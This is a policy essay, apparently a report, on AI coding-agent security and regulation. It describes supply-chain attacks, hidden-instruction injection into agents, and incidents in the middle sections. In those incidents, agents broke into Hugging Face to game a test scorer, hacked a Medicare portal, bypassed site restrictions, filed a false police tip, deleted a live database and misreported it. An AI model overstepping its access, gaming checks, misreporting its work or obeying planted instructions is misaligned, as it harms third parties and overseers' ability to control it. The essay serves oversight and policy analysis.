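Congress has left this gap partly on purpose. The June discussion draft left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that the July FRONTIER Act generally preserved the states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. This division of work is defensible, but it only helps if the states use their authority, and the three state laws on frontier developers don't regulate the permissions that customers grant.

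### The few places where a rule can be enforced

Supporters can accept these gaps and still prefer to regulate developers, because an imperfect rule that officials can enforce may do more good than a better one they can't. Thousands of companies use coding agents, and no agency could inspect all their settings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. It suggests that with so few, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from scratch. It also warns that requiring tests before release is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Still, it is realistic to ask for a team large enough to oversee five companies.

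Developers can also pass rules on to the companies that build on their models. A developer that hosts its own model could require these companies to use a sandbox, report incidents and keep powerful credentials away from unattended agents, and it could cut off any that refused. A law aimed at five developers might therefore improve security at thousands of companies.

Regulating developers works much less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw a copy already running on someone else's computer. Even the developer of a hosted model, who sees the commands the model writes, may not know whether they run in a test environment or on a live payment system. Finding out would mean looking more closely at customers' work, which many customers negotiate contracts to prevent. The developer also earns money from customers who want their agents to do more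 with less supervision, so it has little reason to enforce strict conditions on them unless it has to pay for some of the damage their agents cause.

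## What happens when a coding tool is compromised

The case for stricter rules depends on the factual claim that an attacker who takes over one tool with wide access can harm everybody who uses it. Several attacks since 2025 have tested that claim. In most of them, the number of people exposed was a poor indicator of how many were harmed.

### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The attack targeted the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software. The extension had about 964,000 installations at the time.

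According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used a build credential with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process put that code into version 1.84.0. The public vulnerability record *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) explains that the code ran when a developer opened the extension. It tried to start the Amazon Q agent with instructions to wipe data, but failed because of a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had changed nothing in any customer's systems.

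There was no known damage, but it is unclear how many people were exposed. The figure of 964,000 counts installations of all versions of the extension, and AWS did not say how many people had the compromised version. Amazon published that version on 17 July and did not know anything was wrong until outside researchers contacted it on 23 July, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025). It released a clean version the next day.

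SC Media reported that the attacker told the news site 404 Media the code was defective on purpose, as a warning. That may be true, or it may be an excuse for a typing mistake. Either way, the defect protected users, because none of Amazon's checks caught the code before release. In its first public notice, AWS described only an "attempted" unapproved change. It later acknowledged in an updated bulletin that customers had received malicious code.

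If the instructions had worked, the damage would have depended on what each user's agent could access. The incident is good evidence that one bad update can reach a very large number of users, but weak evidence about how many of them it would have harmed.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a second Amazon Q problem, a flaw that could make a developer's computer run commands hidden in a malicious project if the developer opened the project and trusted it. Those commands could have stolen cloud credentials, according to SC Media. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May, which most users received automatically. Automatic updates can spread repairs as quickly as they spread malicious code, so a rule that slowed all updates would also delay repairs.

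### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use AI models from many companies. Many agents and their plug-ins depend on it, though it is not an agent itself. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of packages for the Python programming language.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM there. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its own release process. The attack was part of a longer campaign, which Datadog Security Labs tracked through Trivy, the JavaScript package store npm and the security company Checkmarx. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes the first break-in at Trivy to an autonomous AI bot. Integrity360 sells security services, and its account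 is the only one of these to mention a bot. Even if that is right, the attackers used an ordinary stolen credential to get from Trivy to LiteLLM.

The malware searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. On company servers, it also tried to spread to neighbouring machines and leave a back door. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this kind of attack can keep going because some of the stolen keys belong to people who publish their own packages, which the attackers can then poison too.

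Estimates of the exposure differ a lot. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the bad versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 47,000 in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM put the period at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it hosts the packages and timed each step of its own response. But download counts don't measure the number of victims, because a company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day onto temporary machines with nothing worth stealing. A single download onto a laptop that holds the company's credentials can give an attacker access to everything the company runs.

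Many of the people exposed got LiteLLM through other software that depended on it, without choosing it themselves. FutureSearch, an AI research company, found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions to be installed. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Users who had set a specific version in advance were safe, including everyone who ran LiteLLM's own ready-made server image.

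The malware was discovered partly by luck. An engineer at FutureSearch was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, and one of its plug-ins installed LiteLLM without anyone asking for it. A bug in the malware then made it start copies of itself until the computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that the engineer used another AI tool, Claude Code, to help find the cause.

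This is the second case in which an attacker's mistake limited the harm or exposed the attack. Attacks without such mistakes are less likely to be on record, so we should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the known cases.

The damage at FutureSearch was minimal, and no user data leaked. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, fared worse. It confirmed a security incident and called itself one of thousands of affected firms, Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. That figure is Mercor's own, and the company had an obvious interest in not looking uniquely careless. A hacking gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' information, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised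 LiteLLM packages*. Mercor confirmed the incident a week after the attack, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) listed it as the first victim to confirm a breach.

PyPI now recommends that developers wait a few days before installing any new release. Three days would have been more than enough in this case. The advice might work less well if everyone followed it, because the user who noticed the problem had installed the package at once. But PyPI also relies on researchers who scan new packages without waiting for a crash.

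The LiteLLM case is the best evidence among the AI cases that one compromised component can harm many organisations. The compromise was dangerous because so many programs installed LiteLLM automatically and ran it on machines that held valuable keys. A rule that covered only the largest providers of coding agents would probably have missed LiteLLM.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. They can install add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub. These add-ons, called "skills", combine written instructions with small programs. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates an installed skill from the agent, so the skill gets the agent's full authority.

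The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Two weeks later the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) raised the count of malicious skills to 824. Most of these posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, and led users to install a program that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

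Other counts are higher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis that by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. The counts may differ partly because it is hard to decide which skills are malicious. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 skills by three scanners. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three.

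None of these figures is a count of victims. Download numbers don't help much either, because the attackers inflated them to make their skills look popular. The large number of malicious skills reflects how easy they were to publish more than how much harm they did, since publishing one took only a text file and an account more than a week old.

The typical malicious skill falsely listed another program as a requirement and included directions for getting it, which a person, or the agent acting for them, might follow. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that hidden instructions in some skills' documentation made agents run harmful commands using the agents' own legitimate access. But Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found almost no hidden-instruction attacks. The disagreement is partly about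 definitions, because Guo and colleagues classify most of the fake requirements as impersonation of a trusted program, yet also use one as their example of a phishing email rewritten for an AI agent.

OpenClaw responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. This is a sensible step against the attacks seen so far. When Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools, VirusTotal ranked first on skills that real attackers had published, but near the bottom on a broader set that included more hidden instructions. OpenClaw warned users that a skill that tells an agent in plain language to do something harmful won't match any virus signature.

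### The Binance theft

The largest loss involving an AI tool came in late October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, an exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that took five months. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several rounds of interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen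 credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transactions, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes before moving on to others.

Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reported that Binance had also replaced 98% of what was missing with its own money. The company promised to cover every customer's losses. Binance therefore seems to have borne most of the cost, although customers could not deposit or withdraw while it checked its systems.

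People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post in November that the tool was the only new element in the attack, and that every other step could have happened without AI. On this view, the new element was the victim's AI, whether or not the attackers had any. One could equally stress how much of the attack relied on old-fashioned deception. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) noted that Binance's report does not show that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

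I think the argument turns on what the tool could reach that the engineer could not.

If the second engineer already had access to the two developers' systems, the tool saved the attackers some time. If only the tool had that access, Binance had created the security hole by connecting the tool too widely. Even without it, attackers with five months might well have found another way in.

The theft shows how large a loss one hijacked tool can cause. The tool was Binance's own, so this is not an example of harm spreading through a shared supplier, and supervising the big providers would have done little to change how Binance had connected it.

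### SolarWinds needed no AI

The most serious compromise of this kind happened in 2020, before coding agents existed. The American company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that built Orion and added a back door to its official updates. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

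SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attackers' purpose was mainly espionage. The affected updates began in March 2020, and nobody warned about them until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

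Orion, a trusted program with wide access, had already exposed thousands of organisations through a single update, with no AI involved. None of the AI cases has caused as much confirmed harm to many important organisations at once. This complicates the view that wide access alone should make a coding agent critical infrastructure, because Orion would qualify too. The US government's main response was to tighten its own purchasing rules. The executive order that created the "critical software" category came five months after the compromise was discovered.

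Still, agents differ from Orion in ways that could make a similar attack worse. Breadth of access is the smallest difference. Orion could already see across a whole network and often held powerful credentials, but a coding agent may also have access to the source code and the power to release changes. This matters if the attacker wants to sabotage what the victim sells.

Speed could matter more. The SolarWinds attackers broke further into fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations that had installed their back door. They wanted to avoid notice, but they also had to study each network by hand, and skilled spies are scarce. A hijacked agent could do much of that work in every organisation at once. The Amazon Q attacker was relying on something like this, and told the agent to find and delete each user's data, leaving it to work out the details, rather than writing a program to do it.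 For simple theft, the advantage is small, since the LiteLLM malware collected keys very quickly without AI.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The biggest difference between an agent and an ordinary program is that an attacker can sometimes control the agent without breaking into anything. An ordinary program treats a document as data, so it may display the words "send me the passwords" but won't obey them. An AI model receives both its user's request and the contents of the files it opens as text, and it has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. If it gets this wrong, whoever wrote the file can direct the agent and use whatever access it has.

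A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and package documentation. An attacker could put an instruction in any of these, and the agent might follow it even if the provider's update channel were secure and all the software the deployer had installed were genuine. This weakens the argument for protecting agents mainly by guarding their providers, and supports the view that developers should deal with the problem in training.

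So far, though, attackers seem to prefer ordinary malware, and some evidence suggests this is because it is more reliable than hidden instructions, which work only if the model follows them. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills and ran them with a real coding agent in a sealed environment, 94.5% of those that used harmful code were confirmed to do harm, against 75.8% of those that used hidden instructions. But a failure rate of about one in four would hardly deter someone who could try the same attack on thousands of agents for almost nothing. Hidden instructions are also harder to detect. The best specialised detector found 98.4% of the attacks that used code but a far smaller share of those that used instructions.

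Least privilege limits the damage whatever the attacker's method, and also when an agent causes harm with no attacker involved. It helps less when the agent's job requires it to read everything.

### Agents that only read

The main danger with a read-only agent is a leak, which can be nearly as bad as sabotage if it includes a password. On most machines, the most damaging thing the LiteLLM malware did was read files. A deployer can reduce this risk by keeping credentials where the agent can't read them.

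Knowledge of security flaws is a harder problem, because finding them may be the reason for using the agent. Suppose 500 companies ask one provider's agent to look for flaws in their code. Each company gets a list of its own flaws and starts to repair them. If the provider keeps the results, it has all 500 lists. Some of the flaws will be in packages also used by thousands of other organisations that never asked for a scan and may not know they are exposed. Anyone who stole the lists could start breaking in without having to search for flaws first.

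The collection's danger depends on how long the provider keeps it and how quickly people make repairs. A customer can negotiate a deletion date for its own results but has no say over the other 499 lists, even though the collection as a whole makes the provider an attractive target.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest real example of both the benefit and the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good. These organisations had about two months' head start before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. That release had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

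How much they gained is uncertain. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders most need to find flaws, which is a reason not to overstate the benefit. But a model that can show that a flaw is exploitable helps a busy security team decide what to repair first.

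The programme also concentrated knowledge of vulnerabilities at Anthropic. When it announced Glasswing, the company said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that most were still unrepaired. Security researchers normally keep such details private until somebody can fix them, but it is much less common for one company to hold so many at once and to choose which organisations get early access to the tool that finds them. A small online shop benefits when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, but it had no place in the programme and could not check how well Anthropic protected the details of unrepaired flaws.

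Restricting access may not have kept outsiders from using the model either. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) claims that the data stolen from Mercor after the LiteLLM attack included information about how Anthropic named its tools, and that unauthorised users worked out how to use Mythos from this information. Halborn is a security company writing about somebody else's breach, so its account calls for some caution. If it is right, the outsiders gained a powerful tool for searching for flaws, but not necessarily Anthropic's list of the flaws it had already found.

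## What happens when an agent exceeds its instructions

The attacks described so far began with a person who wanted to steal or destroy something. An agent can also do harm that nobody intended. Ordinary software can too, as when a faulty backup program overwrites the files it should protect, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote. An agent receives a goal and chooses the steps, so it may choose a harmful one that nobody programmed or requested.

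People also exceed their instructions. A contractor under pressure to finish a job might borrow a colleague's password. But a contractor is one person and risks prosecution, while a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, all inclined to take the same shortcut. Several incidents in 2026 showed that the risk is real, though nearly all the documented ones happened while AI companies were testing or using their own models.

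### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers to download. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had exercises that were impossible to complete because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

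The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. Hundreds of them attacked a real company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so clearer instructions might not have stopped them.

The damage was serious but limited. OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and data, and had verified that its published software was clean.

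That last finding matters most for the question of critical infrastructure, because a malicious change to something Hugging Face distributes could have reached many other organisations. The agents came fairly close to this when they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but nobody accepted the proposed change and it never reached users. Agents also gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

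METR's account is the best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it has large gaps. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying one week of activity. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it had disclosed every removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the extent of the damage. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using a model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that this model often adopted the attackers' point of view and may have made their conduct sound better than it was.

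### A Medicare portal and a false police tip

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June. After failing to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

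OpenAI told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder incidents. Anthropic's model Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each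 agency and briefed the White House.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

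Strictly speaking, then, the model may not have broken its instructions. A person would have known not to invent a witness, but people who write instructions for an agent cannot list everything a sensible person would avoid. Least privilege would also have helped, since an agent without permission to submit forms could not have sent the tip.

### How long it took to notice

These incidents differ greatly in severity, but in two of them the developer took about two months to notice what its agent had done:

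| Incident | Date | Time until the developer detected it | Time from detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 8 days from the start, and another day to connect it to Hugging Face | 1 day |
| Medicare breach | 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made contact to discuss the role of OpenAI's agents. But Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. The other two organisations apparently knew nothing until the developers told them.

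A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only part of the delay. New York's 72-hour limit is far shorter than the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Australia after recording the breach, but it would not have affected the eight weeks before that. For the police tip, almost all the delay came before discovery. The state laws on frontier developers would probably not have required a report of either incident, since neither caused the kind of harm they cover. A report to a state office also doesn't necessarily reach the victim.

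The notice also has to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI emailed an address where the Australian agency receives security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Although some of the delay was the government's own, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for taking nearly three months to disclose what had happened and called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

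Detection is not enough if nobody stops the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied software packages, so they shut it down and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

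Anthropic had a similar problem with detection. In separate incidents, its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, and the earliest, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is a sensible precaution for testing, but customers whose agents need the internet for their work cannot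 adopt it.

### What tests reveal about customers' agents

None of these incidents involved a paying customer's agent. The developers argue that this makes the incidents weak evidence about the products people buy, and in several respects they are right. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, trained to be unusually persistent, that OpenAI never intended to sell. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved and ran without its normal cyber safeguards. METR thought those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

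Anthropic's hacking incidents also happened under unusual conditions. A mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, though Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four known incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

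The Medicare breach is the best evidence against this argument. Nobody had told the agent to attack anything. It was doing the kind of research a consultancy or newspaper might assign to a commercial product, and it broke into a website when it couldn't get the data. The breach shows that an agent can turn to hacking without having a hacking exercise to complete, though not that Claude would do the same, because the agent came from a different company and lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic's follow-up work is also less reassuring than its conclusion. When researchers edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it.

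Whether customers are safer depends heavily on safeguards that outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic told Congress that the protections in its released products would have prevented its first three hacking incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. OpenAI makes a similar claim about the Hugging Face attack. Both companies may well be right, but a bank that relies on their safeguards has to trust their claims.

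The tests are good evidence of what agents can do when safeguards fail or somebody removes them, but much weaker evidence of how often this will happen to customers. Developers deliberately give agents hard and sometimes impossible tasks, then search enormous numbers of records for misconduct. Customers mostly give agents easier work, but they run them on live systems with real credentials and have fewer people checking for misconduct.

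The best-known customer cases involve visible damage. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database, despite his instructions to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than the AI.

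Both cases suggest that ordinary access controls would have prevented the harm, as supporters of ordinary procurement would expect. Replit's repair also shows why a provider's default settings matter, since one change protected every customer who had not separated the databases. A deleted database is easy to notice, but a customer may never notice that an agent read a file it shouldn't have or worked around a restriction on somebody else's website. Even if the customer notices, it generally has no duty to publish the incident. The small number of known customer cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

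### Who is liable

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written with human intruders in mind. It generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. A prosecutor could argue that the agents were OpenAI's tools and that the company kept running them after clear warnings, but that sounds more like recklessness than intent. The act punishes recklessly caused damage only if the access itself was intentional.

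Courts can attribute an employee's intent to a company, and one could argue that they might do the same with an agent that acted deliberately. But an agent is not legally an employee, and extending the rule would make a company criminally responsible for a state of mind that no person had. The act's provision for private lawsuits also excludes claims of negligent software design, probably the most natural complaint about an agent that hacks strangers.

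Ordinary negligence law is a better fit, because the victim does not have to prove that anybody intended the harm. The question is whether the company took reasonable care to prevent something it could have foreseen. OpenAI could point out that its agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Its opponents could reply that the June alert, and the discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, made a further escape foreseeable, even if the exact route was not.

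California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, centers on the allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). An AI safety group had already sued over the same incident, ABC News reported.

Consumer law may be easier for a state to use than for a private group. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, lets the attorney general seek penalties for unlawful or unfair business practices, while private plaintiffs generally have to show they lost money or property. Consumer law works best when a company has misled its customers, for example by advertising a safeguard that doesn't work, and is less suited to a break-in at a company that never bought the agent.

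Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or blame somebody else. So if the online shop's coding agent broke into a supplier's database, the shop could blame the provider's training and the provider could blame the shop's settings, but neither could argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. The shop might have a weaker claim against the provider than the supplier would, because the shop accepted a contract capping the provider's liability.

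The threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful. But a victim cannot sue over a breach it doesn't know about, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from the company responsible. Liability could even discourage companies from searching old records for incidents, unless the law requires them to look.

### A federal investigator

Some people want a federal body to investigate intrusions by AI agents, with access comparable to what the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. According to The Decoder, METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

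The Hugging Face case is a good argument for having a public body investigate such incidents. METR could study only what OpenAI agreed to, and it admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected how it wrote and edited the report. Even Casar, a member of Congress, did not get the logs he requested from Anthropic. A public body with legal powers could demand the records, choose its own dates and questions, and publish its findings without the company's approval.

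The US has tried something similar for cyber security. The 2021 executive order that created the "critical software" category also set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts to study major incidents. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A successor would need subpoena powers and more protection from political changes. It could also borrow the air safety rule that bars crash investigators' reports from lawsuits for damages. That rule makes companies less afraid to cooperate, although victims would have to prove their cases from other evidence.

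Such a body could have taught other companies a lot after the Hugging Face attack, such as why staff let the tests continue. It would be just as useful after a failure at a paying customer, where the provider and the deployer each hold only some of the records. But it would act only after the harm, and it could recommend changes but not order them.

### Would these measures replace critical-infrastructure rules?

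Liability and independent investigation seem to fit the incidents known so far better than critical-infrastructure status does. None of the incidents caused damage close to national scale, and most of the failures happened inside a few companies that the law can already reach. In the US, designation would have added little beyond intelligence sharing and, once the rule under the 2022 reporting act is final, a duty to report. That duty falls on the organisation that suffers an incident. If an agent broke into a bank's systems, the bank would have to report the break-in once it noticed, but the agent's developer might not have to, even if it discovered what its agent had done.

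The case for stronger rules rests on what nearly happened at Hugging Face. If the agents' change had gone into software that thousands of organisations use, damages paid years later would not have stopped it from spreading, and many victims might never have been able to prove what caused their losses. It would have helped if somebody had had the authority to keep the tests switched off after 5 July. Critical-infrastructure designation would not give a US agency that authority. The White House responded to Anthropic's October disclosures with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), but a directive issued after the event is a poor substitute for the power to halt a dangerous test while it is running.

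## How far users depend on a few providers

A fault in one coding agent can cause damage on a national scale only if many important organisations use that agent. An outage does serious damage only if those organisations also struggle to work without it. Advocates of stricter rules tend to assume both conditions hold. There is decent evidence that developers use AI to write code, but much less about how many of them share a provider. There is also one well-documented case of a very large customer replacing its provider.

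### How much code AI writes

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools daily. It also cites Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's estimate that AI writes about 30% of the company's code, and GitHub's report that Copilot writes an average of 46% of code across all programming languages.

Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so two of the three figures come from a seller with an interest in making the product look indispensable. The figures also depend on what counts as written by AI, since an engineer may accept a suggested line and then rewrite half of it. GitHub's figure presumably covers only Copilot users. The group that collected the figures is campaigning for designation, which gives it a reason to choose high ones. But the figures predate the latest agents, so actual use in late 2026 is probably higher.

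A company can use an agent heavily without depending on it. One that gets half its code from an agent could still manage without it for a month, while one that uses an agent for little besides releasing urgent security fixes might need it back within hours. Many companies had also tried AI without building much on it. An MIT study cited in the same report found that 60% of surveyed corporations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools by 2025, but only 5% had put one into production.

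None of these figures measures concentration. If half of all developers use AI every day, they could be using one product or thirty. Market shares would help, but shares of subscriptions could mislead, because a provider with few customers might still serve most of the country's power companies. The most useful figure would be the number of essential organisations that let the same agent, or agents built on the same model, change live systems. British financial firms must start submitting supplier registers in 2027, which may eventually provide part of that figure for their industry. Because few companies build the leading models, it is plausible that coding agents are already a shared dependency, but this remains unproven.

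### The same average with a much worst year

Common-mode failure can be dangerous even when it doesn't raise the average number of victims. If 100 firms each use a different coding agent, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in any year, attackers get into an average of one firm a year. The chance that they get into none is 37%, and the chance that they get into ten or more is less than one in ten million.

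If all 100 firms use the same agent, again with a 1% yearly chance of compromise, and a compromise reaches every user, the average is still one compromised firm a year. But no firms are compromised in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 are compromised in the other year. With separate agents, the chance of all 100 being compromised in one year is 1 in 10^200.

Real markets fall between these extremes. The average stays at about one firm a year in every row below:

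| Arrangement | At least one firm compromised | At least 25 firms | All 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One agent for 40 firms, separate agents for the other 60 | 46% | 1% | Practically zero |
| Four agents with 25 firms each, nothing in common | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four agents with 25 firms each, half of each agent's risk from one shared model | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
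| One agent for all 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When a provider gains market share, a compromise of its agent affects more firms but becomes no more likely. If the leading agent grew from 40 customers to 80, the chance of a mass compromise would stay at 1% a year, but the number of firms affected would double.

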